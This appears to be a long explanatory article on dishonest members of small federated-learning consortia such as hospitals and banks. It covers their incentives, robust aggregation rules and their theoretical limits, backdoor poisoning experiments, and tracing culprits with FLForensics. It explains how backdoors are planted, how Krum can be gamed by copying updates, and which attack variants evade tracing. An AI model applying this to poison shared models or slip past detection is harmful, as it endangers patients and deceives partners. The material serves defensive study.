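After joining a consortium, a firm may hide part of its data. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) explain that this is tempting because the firm can still train its own model on all its data, so under-reporting hurts its rivals more than itself. They designed a contract that gives the firm with the most data all the other firms' data, and gives the others just enough to raise every firm's profit by the same percentage, so no firm's profit falls relative to another's.

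In simulations with hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, the contract raised profits by between 8% and 68%. A single firm that under-reported its data gained at most 0.038%, and when two did so, neither gained more than about 1.4%. But the firms in this scheme give copies of their data to a trusted centre, which can count them. A coordinator in federated learning receives no copies, so it could not enforce the contract in this form.

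Free-riding is milder than sabotage because the member wants to save effort, not to hurt anyone. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) show that a naive scheme can lead to so much free-riding that the benefits of sharing data disappear. They propose tying the accuracy of the model a member receives to the data it contributes, without payments.

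If one of the five lenders sent nothing and the coordinator averaged the other four figures, the squared error would rise only from 0.2 to 0.25. The lender that used 4% of its records and claimed to have used them all would raise it to 1.2 for its rivals. Lazy members therefore do less harm when they admit to contributing little, but a rule that rewards members for the size of their claimed contribution encourages them to exaggerate it.

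Rivalry gives members another reason to contribute less, since contributing reduces their competitive advantage. Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, simulated organisations that decide how much artificial training data to generate for a shared model. Stronger competition led them to generate less and reduced their combined benefit.

*Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes separating rivals. Members tell a trusted coordinator whom they compete with, and an algorithm forms groups in which nobody helps a competitor, even indirectly, and every member both gives and receives help. Banks in the same region, for example, would go into different groups but could train with banks from other regions. This removes the competitive motive for sabotage, but it makes the groups smaller, so a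 member that cheats for some other reason has more influence.

### How closely real members resemble the players

The strongest result depends on the cheat being able to remove all of its noise from its own copy of the model. That is harder when training takes many rounds, because every later update starts from a model that already contains the noise. Even Dorner and colleagues let a cheat remove only the noise it added in the last round. If a lender could remove none of it, its own squared error would rise as much as its rivals', by a²/N², and its reward would change by (1 − λ) × a²/N². It would gain only if λ were below 1, meaning that it cared more about its rivals' errors than about its own accuracy, which is probably true of few firms that choose to train a model jointly.

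Real members may also work together on later projects. A lender that the others expel has only its own records to use, so its squared error rises from 0.2 to 1. The remaining four lose its data, so their error rises to 0.25. At λ = 1, the cheat therefore loses 0.75 for each later project it misses, compared with the 1 it gained by cheating with noise of size 5. With only one more project planned, cheating would be worthwhile even if the others were certain to find out. With ten more, a 14% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. At λ = 10, the same chance would be enough with only one more project.

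Expulsion and contractual penalties work only if the other members can discover who cheated. Reputation may also deter firms, since a known cheat could lose partners outside the consortium. Tsoy and Konstantinov leave reputation out of their model, and the one-off game cannot account for it.

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that even without rivalry, members who care only about the model's accuracy on their own data can gain from exaggerating their updates if their data differ. A children's hospital that trains with four general hospitals might triple its updates so that the shared model fits children better. In a numerical example with four members, one member cuts its own loss from 1.56 to 0.88 by tripling its updates, and raises another member's loss from 3.69 to 5.39.

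Chakarov and colleagues also simulated three participants with different data, one of whom exaggerated its updates. Exaggerating helped that participant on handwriting and on text from Shakespeare, but barely on Twitter posts. A payment scheme that charged members for unusually large updates removed the incentive. In one respect, this motive fits real consortia better than sabotage does, because the cheat wants to use the shared model and doesn't need to remove any damage from its own copy.

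### Drug companies, banks and hospitals

How much a member gains from another's failure depends on its market. The game-theoretic papers do not measure the motives of real members, so the comparison below is inferred from how these markets work.

Drug companies can gain a great deal from a rival's failure. If two of them are seeking a drug for the same disease, a misleading prediction could delay one by months and give the other a head start. But a saboteur would not know which prediction its rival would rely on, and the rival would test promising compounds in the laboratory before investing heavily in them. Each company also has many projects that would benefit from a good model. Its most valuable secret is probably its data on promising compounds, so a company that wants to protect its lead has more reason to withhold that data than to send false updates.

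Banks have mixed interests in each other's fraud detection. Criminals may move to whichever bank is easiest to cheat, so a bank could benefit a little if a rival's detection got worse. But stolen money often passes through several banks, and a fraud that one bank misses can become a problem for the next. Customers also rarely choose a bank for its fraud model. The motive to sabotage should be stronger for a model that predicts loan defaults, since lenders compete directly on the rates they offer. It should be weakest between banks that serve different regions.

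A public hospital gains almost nothing when another hospital misses a case of pneumonia. Private hospitals can be rivals. Nguyen and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which three for-profit healthcare organisations train a model to detect diabetic eye disease while competing for the same customers. Even then, an organisation would gain only if customers noticed the difference in accuracy. Hospitals have more ordinary reasons to misbehave. They may free-ride to save the time their radiologists would spend labelling scans, and a hospital with unusual patients has a reason to exaggerate its updates even if it means the others no harm.

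## The view that a consortium must withstand a dishonest member

The optimistic and pessimistic views both depend on guesses about what members want. Security engineers usually leave motives aside, assume that some number of participants will misbehave, and design a system that still works when they do. Researchers call such a participant "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) lists software and hardware bugs, data poisoning and malicious players as possible causes. A consortium that can withstand one Byzantine member is therefore equally protected against a dishonest manager, an employee with a grudge, an intruder and a broken preprocessing script.

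Engineers write the assumption down as a threat model, which states what kinds of attackers a system can defend against. A common threat model treats the participants as "honest but curious", meaning that attackers may eavesdrop on the system but can't affect how it operates (UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, 2024). This model assumes that no participant will poison the training, so a security guarantee limited to honest-but-curious members doesn't cover poisoning.

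### Two European threat models

TRUMPET, an EU-funded project, set out to build a federated platform for cancer research with two hospital partners, in Meldola, Italy, and Liège, Belgium. In *Introducing the TRUMPET project*, Pedrouzo-Ulloa, Ramon and colleagues describe the members much as the optimists do, as a limited number of known organisations that can be held liable if they deviate from the protocol. But they add that the honest-but-curious assumption does not always hold in practice, and they plan for dishonest members and a dishonest coordinator.

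FLUTE, a second EU project, builds on TRUMPET's platform to improve the diagnosis of prostate cancer. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it has three clinical or data partners, each from a different country. A draft from HL7 Europe, a health-data standards body, describes the threat models of both projects (*Requirements Federated Learning and mUlti-party computation Techniques for prostatE cancer*). TRUMPET supports an honest-but-curious model and one in which at least 80% of the parties, including the data owners and the coordinator, are honest. FLUTE replaces the 80% with an unspecified fraction t and allows for collusion among the rest. In another version of FLUTE's model, the honest data owners together hold at least a fraction t of all records.

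In a group of fewer than five parties, the assumption that at least 80% are honest means that all of them are. Three data owners and a coordinator make four parties, so one dishonest party leaves only 75% honest. TRUMPET's two hospitals and a coordinator make three, so one dishonest party leaves 67%. A group needs at least five parties, such as four hospitals and a coordinator, to include a dishonest one and still be 80% honest.

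The result also depends on who counts as a party. FLUTE's version includes "innovators", the developers who use the platform to build models. Adding one innovator to the three data owners and the coordinator makes five parties, so if one cheats, exactly 80% are still honest. But if the three data owners are equal in size, a dishonest one still has a third of the weight in the average, so adding the innovator does not make the model any safer.

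Counting data reflects influence more closely, because the plain average weights members by their data. It also means that one large hospital can break the assumption alone. If t is 80% and the five hospitals have 4,000, 2,500, 1,500, 1,000 and 1,000 X-rays, honest members hold only 60% of the data when the largest hospital cheats, and 75% when only the second largest does. The two smallest could both cheat and leave honest members with exactly 80%.

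This version relies on true record counts, which the coordinator can't check. FLUTE also allows a member to be a "data hub" that gathers records from several institutions. HL7 Europe notes that one of those institutions might collude with other parties to bias the results. An honest hub could then train on false records.

Describing an attack in a threat model does not protect against it. The FLUTE draft names poisoning and attempts to extract private information as the two main types of attack, but none of the 15 user requirements that HL7 Europe lists for the platform mentions poisoning. One high-priority requirement is to protect privacy when some parties are malicious, and a medium-priority one is to log the training so that it can be audited after an incident. CERN's *Federated Learning Technology* describes a server "designed against" data poisoning, which is a statement of intent rather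 than a test result.

### How much one member can move the model

Suppose four honest hospitals each send an update of +1 for some parameter and a fifth sends −4. With equal weights the average is zero, so the fifth hospital's update cancels the other four and the parameter does not change. In a consortium of 50, a dishonest member would have to send −49 to do the same.

If norm bounding caps updates at size 1, the most harmful update the dishonest member can send is −1, which causes the 40% and 4% losses worked out earlier. In general, if the honest members agree and the dishonest member has a share p of the weight, a capped update in the opposite direction leaves 1 − 2p of the progress.

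The formula shows that a cap on updates is not enough, because a dishonest member can also overstate how much data it has. If all five members have the same amount and one claims four times that, its weight is 4/8, or half, and a capped update of −1 cancels the other four. In a group of 50, the same lie gives it a weight of 4/53, or 7.5%, and training keeps 85% of its progress.

A large hospital doesn't need to lie about how much data it has. The one with 4,000 of the 10,000 X-rays has a true weight of 40%, so it can remove 80% of each round's progress while staying within the cap.

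The consortium can limit weights as well as updates, for example by giving every member a weight of 20%. When every member is honest, however, equal weights would make the model fit the largest hospital's patients less well, because each X-ray at the two smallest hospitals would count four times as much as an X-ray at the largest.

Planting a backdoor takes smaller updates than stopping the training. The attacker only has to push the model in a direction that the honest members' updates don't oppose, because their data doesn't contain the trigger. If the honest updates in that direction are zero, one dishonest member out of five, with its updates capped, moves the model by 0.2 per round, or 2 after ten rounds. With 50 members, it moves the model by only 0.2 in ten rounds. In practice, honest training may undo some of this, but the cap alone doesn't prevent it.

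### Aggregation rules for small groups

Robust aggregation rules such as the median, the trimmed mean and Krum replace the plain average. In their basic form, they count each member's update once, regardless of the size of its dataset, so a member gains no extra weight by overstating how much data it has.

In the earlier example, four hospitals sent updates of +0.02, +0.04, +0.02 and 0 for one parameter, and the fifth sent −0.90. The four honest updates average 0.02, but an equally weighted average of all five is −0.164.

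The median is the middle of the five sorted values, which is 0.02. One cheat among five can move the median only between the two middle honest values. Those values are equal here, so no false number would have changed the result. Three members are enough to tolerate one cheat, but the cheat can then move the median anywhere between the two honest values.

The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. It discards −0.90 and 0.04, and the remaining three average 0.013. It also needs at least three members, and with exactly three it equals the median.

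Krum compares whole updates and keeps only one in each round, discarding the work of every other member. As defined in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), the coordinator adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of members and f is the number it expects to be dishonest. It keeps the update with the smallest total. With five members and one expected to be dishonest, it compares each update with its two nearest neighbours. Krum's guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 members, so five is the minimum for one dishonest member.

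Norm bounding, the cap used above, limits the size of each member's update but discards none. With two equal members, a dishonest one can cancel the honest one's update. With three, one dishonest member still leaves a third of the progress. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend a version called centred clipping. The coordinator starts with a guess of the average update, measures each update's difference from it, shortens any difference that exceeds a fixed radius, and adds the average of the resulting differences to the guess. The proof that this works covers groups in which at most 10% of members are dishonest, so a consortium would need at least ten members for the proof to cover one dishonest member.

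| Rule | What the coordinator uses | Fewest members for one cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle value for each parameter | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | The average without the highest and lowest values | 3 |
| Krum | One member's whole update | 5 |
| Norm bounding | All updates, with long ones shortened | 3 (10 for the centred clipping proof) |

The minimums rise if members collude. If two of five members are dishonest, the honest members are still a majority, so the median still lies somewhere between the lowest and highest of the three honest values. The trimmed mean must drop two values from each end, which leaves only one. Krum would need seven members.

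Robust aggregation rules protect against dishonest members but not against a dishonest coordinator, because the coordinator computes the result. TRUMPET's threat model allows for a dishonest coordinator.

### Honest members with unusual data

A rule that ignores outlying updates may also ignore information about unusual patients. Suppose four general hospitals and a children's hospital, all honest, train a model in which one parameter matters only for children's chests. The children's hospital sends an update of +1 for that parameter, and the others send 0. The plain average moves the parameter by 0.2, but the median and the trimmed mean leave it unchanged. If this happens in every round, the model never learns the pattern found only in the children's hospital's data.

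Karimireddy and colleagues measured this loss on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They simulated 20 honest participants with differing data, in which some digits were much rarer than others. The plain average reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Below 90%, the model had learned only the two or three most common digits. When the participants' data came from the same source, Krum and the median both reached about 98%. Centred clipping lost no accuracy in either case.

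A dishonest member can make the problem worse without sending anything that looks false. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a "mimic" attack, in which dishonest workers copy one honest worker's update and so give that worker's data too much influence. They tested it with 25 workers, five of them dishonest. The table shows accuracy when the workers' data differed. The last column covers bucketing, a remedy described below.

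| Rule | Accuracy under the mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Median | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% |

The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Before bucketing, every robust rule did worse than the undefended average. An example with five members shows how Krum can fail. Krum keeps the update with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours, in this case two. Suppose the four honest updates all lie at distance d from one another, and the dishonest member copies hospital A's. Hospital A's two nearest neighbours are the copy, at distance 0, and one other hospital, so its total is d². Every other honest hospital has a total of 2d². Krum therefore keeps A's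 update, or the identical copy, and ignores the other three hospitals.

To carry out the attack, a member must know another member's update, and Karimireddy and colleagues assume that dishonest members may know it. An ordinary member sees only the shared model and could at best approximate the update of a hospital with similar patients. But a lead member that also runs the server may see every update.

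Bucketing puts the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the group averages. These averages differ less from each other than the original updates do, so the rule is less likely to ignore the same member every time. But one bad update corrupts its whole group's average. With five members in groups of two, the coordinator has three averages, one of which includes the dishonest member's update, so the dishonest share rises from 20% to 33%. The median can still tolerate that share, but Krum can't be used because it needs five inputs.

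*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing reduces the differences only on average over the random draws, so an attacker can do the most damage in rounds with an unlucky draw. It recommends nearest-neighbour mixing instead, which replaces each update with the average of its closest neighbours before the coordinator applies an aggregation rule.

For a small consortium with varied patients, these results favour centred clipping over Krum or the plain median. However, the evidence comes from images of digits rather than X-rays, and the consortium still has to choose the clipping radius. If the radius is too small, clipping also shortens the updates of an honest hospital with unusual patients.

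### The limit on every rule

A cleverer rule can't remove the problem entirely, because the coordinator sometimes has no way to tell an honest oddity from a lie. Suppose that the best value of some parameter is 1 for hospital A's patients and 0 for the patients that hospitals B, C, D and E report. Two explanations are possible:

- Hospital E is the cheat and has invented its data. The honest members are A, B, C and D, and the best shared value is their average, 0.25.
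- Hospital A is the cheat and has invented its unusual patients. The honest members are B, C, D and E, and the best shared value is 0.

The coordinator receives the same updates under either explanation, so any rule has to give the same answer in both cases. The safest answer is 0.125, which is off by 0.125 in each case. Any other answer would be further off in one of them. More rounds of training don't help, because they produce the same ambiguous updates.

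Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In the worst case, the error that no method can avoid grows in proportion to the share of cheats and to the squared differences between honest members. Allouah and colleagues made the limit more precise:

error ≥ (1/8μ) × f / (n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

The error is the honest members' extra loss compared with their best shared model. G and B measure heterogeneity, or how differently the honest members' data would change the parameters. G is the difference that remains at the best shared model, and B is how fast the difference grows as the model moves away from it. μ measures how sharply the members' joint loss curves around its lowest point. The example above has B = 0, and its error equals the limit exactly if every hospital's loss has the same simple bowl shape.

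The limit applies only if the share of cheats, f/n, is below 1/(2 + B²). At or above that share, the error can be as large as the attacker likes. The usual claim that a robust rule tolerates any minority of cheats is therefore true only when B is zero. The next table gives the middle factor of the formula, f / (n − (2 + B²)f), for one cheat.

| B² | Fewest members that can tolerate one cheat | Factor with 5 members | Factor with 50 members |
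|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 6 | No limit on the error | 0.022 |

One dishonest member in a consortium of five causes an error at least 16 times as large as one in a consortium of 50. At B² = 3, a consortium of five can't guarantee anything, while the same change in B hardly affects a consortium of 50.

It is hard to say where real hospitals fall in this table. Allouah and colleagues show that, when each member's loss is bowl-shaped, B² is at most 3 if the most sharply curved loss curves twice as sharply as the joint loss does in its flattest direction. That difference in curvature is mild, which suggests that a B² of 3 isn't extreme, but 3 is an upper limit and the true value may be much lower. Allouah and colleagues had difficulty obtaining tight values of G and B even for MNIST, so they used a rough estimate. Obtaining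 tight values would probably be harder for a hospital consortium.

Their experiments had mixed results. In the first, ten honest workers each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine dishonest workers reversed the sign of their updates. The researchers combined four robust rules with nearest-neighbour mixing. All four failed once more than a quarter of the workers were dishonest, which happened when four dishonest workers joined the ten honest ones. A consortium of five would exceed that share with two dishonest members, but not with one.

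In the second experiment, three of the ten workers (30%) were dishonest, and each honest worker held one data point. Training with the trimmed mean and mixing still succeeded. The model was a simple linear one, but the result illustrates that the limit describes the worst case and that many groups will do better.

Large models may also avoid much of the problem. If one model can fit every honest member's training data perfectly, that model is the best one for each of them, so G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach that model despite some dishonest members, as long as B is small enough. They argue that this condition usually holds for realistic neural networks.

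Whether it holds for hospitals depends on why they differ. A large enough model can learn to read both children's and adults' X-rays, so one model can fit hospitals with different patients. But if radiologists at one hospital label a faint shadow "pneumonia" and those at another label the same kind of image "healthy", no model can match both sets of labels. Common labelling rules would therefore make the consortium both more accurate and more resistant to a dishonest member. Adding members also increases resistance. For example, going from five to six lowers the factor from 0.33 to 0.25 when B is zero.

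These proofs concern the model's general accuracy, so a consortium could meet every condition in them and still accept a model with a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues do not address backdoors, which they call a challenging open problem when members' data differ, because an attacker can hide a backdoor among rare cases.

### An experiment with five medical clients

Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, simulated a group of the size discussed here. Five clients trained a shared model for 50 rounds on CT scans of organs, slides of bowel tissue and pictures of kidney cells. Each client's data consisted mostly of one class. The researchers started from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with text, and trained only the final part, which assigns the class.

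Most of their tests alter images after training has finished, which is not poisoning. One set plants a backdoor during training, at three strengths. They compare the plain average with FedProx, a method that penalises each client for moving too far from the shared model during its own training. The ranges below cover the three strengths.

| Method and images | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy on clean images after poisoning | Backdoor success |
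|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, organs | 90.1% | 33.2% | 70.8% |
| Plain average, bowel tissue | 84.7% | 18.7% | 99.9% |
| Plain average, kidney cells | 59.0% | 32.1% | 100% |
| FedProx, organs | 76.1% | 60.7–65.3% | 41.0–50.2% |
| FedProx, bowel tissue | 75.5% | 76.0–76.3% | 50.7–56.0% |
| FedProx, kidney cells | 46.0% | 43.5–45.0% | 99.8–100% |

The plain average's results, which look the worst, probably do not come from a working backdoor. Accuracy on clean images collapsed, and the figures are identical at all three strengths, as would happen if the model gave nearly every image the same answer. If that answer is the attacker's target, the backdoor appears to succeed almost every time. Any hospital would notice such a model on its first day of use.

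The result for FedProx on bowel tissue is more worrying, because the poisoned model was as accurate on clean images as the model trained without an attack, yet the trigger worked more than half the time. FedProx is also a poor defence in principle, because its penalty is part of the code that each client runs, so a member that writes its own update can leave the penalty out.

The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about one dishonest member. The general threat model places the attacker on a single client, but the discussion of the backdoor refers to compromised "clients", so the results may not measure the effect of one compromised client in five. None of the four training methods compared is a robust aggregation rule. One method, FedPer, keeps the final part of the model private to each client and freezes the rest, so a poisoned client should have almost no way to affect the others.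 Under FedPer, the backdoor failed completely on organ scans, as one would expect, but succeeded every time on kidney cells, which is hard to explain.

*A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) describes ten clients, two of them malicious, training on 569 breast cancer records, with a defence that combines anomaly detection with Krum or the median. But the paper states that the attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values" and that its detection scores are "expected" ones. Numbers produced this way can't show how much harm the attacks did or how well the defences worked. The test set also had only 86 records, so a single patient changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point.

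Together, these experiments indicate that poisoning can plant a backdoor in a model that five medical clients train together, without lowering the model's ordinary accuracy. They don't establish how often one client could do it alone, or whether centred clipping or a median would stop it. The digit experiments tested those rules with a similar share of dishonest participants, but only against attacks on general accuracy.

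### What a clean test set would reveal

A coordinator can set aside trusted images and test the shared model on them after every round. If accuracy suddenly drops, it can discard the round and return to the previous model without knowing who caused the damage. This check takes little computation and would catch the collapse that Fime and colleagues saw with the plain average. However, a dishonest member who ruined every round could still prevent the consortium from finishing.

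An attack that only slows training is harder to recognise. If a dishonest member whose influence is capped removes 40% of the progress in each round, training that should take 100 rounds takes about 167. Accuracy on the test set rises slowly, but this also happens when patients differ between hospitals. If the members agreed in advance to stop after 100 rounds, they end up with a weaker model and no obvious sign of an attack.

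Small losses in accuracy are hard to distinguish from random variation. On 1,000 test X-rays, a model with a true accuracy of 85% will usually score between about 83% and 87%, depending on which patients are in the set. Measuring its accuracy to within one percentage point would take about 4,900 X-rays. The coordinator also has no reliable benchmark for comparison.

Average accuracy can conceal harm to one group of patients. Suppose that 5% of the test images show children and the model's accuracy on them falls from 85% to 65%. Overall accuracy drops by only one point. The coordinator could report results for children separately, but a test set of 1,000 images would include only 50 of children. If the coordinator treats only adults and draws the test set from its own patients, there would be none. Members could instead test the shared model on their own records. A children's hospital could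 then find the problem, but the coordinator would have to decide whether to believe a report that it can't check.

A clean test set doesn't reveal a backdoor, because none of its images contains the trigger. In the bowel tissue experiment with FedProx, the poisoned model scored about 76% and the unpoisoned one 75.5%, so a coordinator comparing them would have had no reason in that result to reject the poisoned model. To find the backdoor by testing, the coordinator would have to add the right trigger to its images, and normally only the attacker knows the trigger.

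## Tracing a poisoned model to a member

A backdoor that tests miss during training may be discovered only when the model is in use. Suppose a radiologist at one of five hospitals sees pneumonia on an X-ray with a small white square in the corner, but the model reported healthy lungs. Before the hospitals can hold a member responsible, they must show that someone poisoned the model, that a particular member's updates caused the fault, and that this member acted deliberately. If they are 90% sure of each finding, given the ones before it, they are only 73% sure of all three.

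One misread X-ray does not show that anyone poisoned the model, since a model with 85% accuracy misreads 15 in every 100 even without an attack. The hospitals could add the same square to 100 pneumonia X-rays that the model reads correctly. If most of the answers change to "healthy", and a grey circle of the same size changes few of them, the square is a trigger. But a model can also learn to associate a mark with "healthy" from honest records, for example if the scanner at a clinic that screens healthy people prints a white mark on every image. To prove poisoning, the hospitals need to find falsified records or an update that the prescribed code would not have produced.

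To show that one member's updates caused the fault, investigators need either a record of what each member sent or a new training run without the suspected member.

No calculation on the model can show intent. *FedDebug* (2023), a paper on a tool for finding faulty participants, lists measurement errors, labelling mistakes, communication problems and poisoning as possible causes of the same faults. Evidence of intent has to come from inside the hospital, such as a database log that shows who changed the labels. The training data can also help, because 400 pneumonia images that all carry an identical square and the label "healthy" are hard to explain as an accident. Even then, the culprit may be an employee or an intruder rather than the hospital's management.

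### How FLForensics works

Most research on tracing concerns the second finding. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) developed FLForensics for cases in which prevention has failed. In their tests, using the median, a robust rule, greatly reduced a backdoor's success on one dataset but not on another. With a fifth of the participants malicious, the backdoor worked on 68.2% of triggered CIFAR10 images when the server used the plain average and on 93.0% when it used the median. On MNIST, the median cut the success rate from 95.0% to 1.0%.

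During training, the coordinator saves the shared model and every member's update at regular intervals, by default every ten rounds. Jia and colleagues call these saved rounds checkpoints. After deployment, someone reports a "target input", an input that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify. In the example, this is the white-square X-ray, x, with the wrong answer "healthy", y. The coordinator then gives each member i an influence score:

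s_i = − Σ α_t · ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · g_i,t

The sum runs over the checkpoints t. At each checkpoint, w_t is the shared model, g_i,t is the member's update, and α_t is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training step. The loss ℓ is low when the model assigns a high probability to y as the answer to x. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter.

Suppose the gradient for two parameters is (−2, 1) and the fifth hospital's update is (0.3, −0.1). Multiplying the pairs and adding the results gives −0.7. With a learning rate of 1, this checkpoint adds +0.7 to the hospital's score, because its update made the model more confident that the white-square X-ray was healthy. An update of (0.1, 0.2) from another hospital would add 0. The score is approximate because it assumes that the loss changes linearly within each round and treats each update as if it alone had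 changed the model.

An honest member can also have a high score, so a high score alone is not enough for an accusation. A clinic that mainly screens healthy people trains on many X-rays labelled "healthy", so its updates push the model towards that answer for almost any image, including the one with the white square. The coordinator therefore calculates a second score, s′_i, with the same formula and label but a different image, x′, which can be random noise. The clinic scores highly on both images. The cheating member's updates push the model towards "healthy" mainly when the square is present, so its first score is high and its second is low.

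FLForensics then sorts the members with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without needing to know how many groups there are. Any group with a positive average first score is a suspect. The threshold is the suspects' total second score divided by their total first score:

T = Σ s′_i / Σ s_i

The method flags a suspect group as malicious if the group's ratio of s′ to s is at or below T. It applies the same threshold to each member that fits no group.

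### Results with 100 clients

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one dataset of Twitter posts. They used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, for four of the datasets, and 40 clients, eight of them malicious, for the fifth. Each dataset faced three attacks, and the method classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. It wrongly flagged two of 80 honest clients in one combination, three of 80 in another and one of 32 in a third. It missed two of 20 malicious clients in one combination and one of eight in another.

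Adding the second score reduced the number of honest clients the method flagged on CIFAR10 from nine or ten out of 80 to zero under every attack.

The researchers also changed the attack to make it harder to trace. The table covers some of these tests on CIFAR10, again with 20 malicious clients and 80 honest ones.

| Attack | Backdoor success | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
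| In every round | 68.2% | 0 | 0 |
| In every fifth round | 73.0% | 0 | 0 |
| In every tenth round | 11.6% | 0 | 10 |
| In each round with 50% probability | 54.5% | 2 | 1 |
| In each round with 20% probability | 20.0% | 7 | 1 |
| Trigger in a random place | 10.2% | 6 | 0 |
| Trigger of 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 20 | 10 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that escapes the method also achieves little. The table mostly supports this, but a backdoor that works a fifth of the time could still be useful, for example to a fraud ring that could send more payments to make up for the failures.

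In the last row, the attack failed and all ten clients that the method flagged were innocent. The method flags somebody whenever there is a suspect group, even if nobody cheated. This is because the threshold T is an average of the suspect groups' ratios, weighted by their first scores, so at least one group always lies at or below it.

The hospitals would therefore need to establish that the model was poisoned before they ran the test. Jia and colleagues have a check that treats the reported image as an ordinary error if every suspect group's ratio lies between 0.2 and 5. It correctly classified 96% of 50 images with a trigger and 98% of 50 ordinary errors. Because most errors are ordinary, many of the investigations it prompted could still be false alarms. If one reported error in 100 came from a backdoor, the check would usually flag that one and about two of the other 99, so about two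 thirds of the investigations would be into ordinary errors.

FLForensics does not work for untargeted attacks. An X-ray misread because of such an attack has no trigger that distinguishes it from x′, so the two scores cannot separate the malicious member from the others. FLForensics also cannot trace a member that slows training or slightly lowers accuracy.

### Applying it to five hospitals

The clustering step does not work with five members. Jia and colleagues set the minimum group size at seven, so five hospitals could not form a group, and the formula for T would divide zero by zero. In the experiment with only eight malicious clients, they entered every client's scores twice to make the groups large enough. Entering each hospital's scores seven times would let the program run, but each hospital would then form a group with its own copies. Lowering the minimum would not help, because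 a single cheat cannot form a group.

The two scores are still useful. Suppose the coordinator skips the clustering and treats each hospital as its own group. Hospital A, the screening clinic, scores 0.6 on the white-square image and 0.9 on the random one. Hospital E, the cheat, scores 0.8 and 0.1. The other three have negative first scores, so they are not suspects. T is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71. A's ratio is 1.5 and E's is 0.125, so only E falls below T and the method flags it alone.

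Now suppose nobody cheated, A has the same scores, and E scores 0.1 on both images. T rises to 1.0/0.7, or 1.43, and the method flags E, whose ratio is 1. The earlier check would prevent this mistake because both ratios lie between 0.2 and 5. However, Jia and colleagues chose those limits for an experiment with 100 clients, and five hospitals cannot tell from their own five pairs of scores how often honest members would fall outside them.

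The tests closest in size to a cross-silo consortium have ten clients. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) describes ten clients, two of them malicious, that train a detector of false satellite signals for drones. The coordinator tested every client's behaviour on inputs in which it had altered one signal feature at a time. Over 12 rounds, repeated three times, it flagged malicious clients in all 72 checks and honest clients in one of 288. A false flag only reduced the client's influence in that round. The coordinator needed a list of features to probe, but did not need to know which of them carried the trigger. That list is short for satellite signals, which have few measured properties, but an attacker can put a trigger of any shape anywhere on an X-ray.

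### The first bad prediction

FLForensics starts with a known bad prediction, and Jia and colleagues leave finding it to manual inspection or other software. In a hospital, finding one could take a long time. If the model reports healthy lungs and the radiologist agrees, nobody may look at the X-ray again until the patient gets worse. Tracing then requires that the hospital kept both the image and the model's answer, and that someone suspects more than an ordinary error. A bank would probably learn of a missed fraud sooner, because the customer would complain.

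The member that notices the problem may also be reluctant to report it. A hospital may need permission to share a patient's X-ray, which the coordinator needs to calculate the scores. Reporting the problem also starts an inquiry in which the hospital itself is a suspect.

### A coordinator with its own data

Jia and colleagues assume an honest server. Kuo and colleagues found that the coordinator was usually the consortium's leading member, so in practice the member holding the evidence may be a suspect. It could delete the checkpoints, alter its own stored updates or choose an x′ that makes its ratio look innocent. *FIDELIS* (2025) reduces the reliance on an honest server by having each participant train its own detector of poisoned updates. In a consortium of five, however, the attacker would train one of the five detectors.

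The coordinator may also have kept no record of the updates, since it needs each one only briefly to calculate a plain average. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that methods for tracing poison in federated learning typically assume that someone stored information about the updates during training. A small consortium has little reason to discard updates to save space. The 150 checkpoints for 100 clients on CIFAR10 took up 15.22 gigabytes, so five clients would need less than one gigabyte, although a larger model would need more.

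If the coordinator kept only the shared model from each round, the hospitals can still find out when the backdoor appeared by testing each version on the white-square image. They may also be able to recover a missing update. In the earlier example of a false update, the parameter changed by −0.069. If the other four hospitals kept their updates, they can show that these account for +0.021. The fifth hospital must have contributed the remaining −0.09, and dividing by its weight of 10% gives the false update, −0.90. This works only for a plain average with known weights. The four must also be honest, since they could blame the fifth by changing their own figures. Secure aggregation makes it difficult to identify the responsible member, as *FedAttr* (2026) explains.

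### Honest hospitals that look guilty

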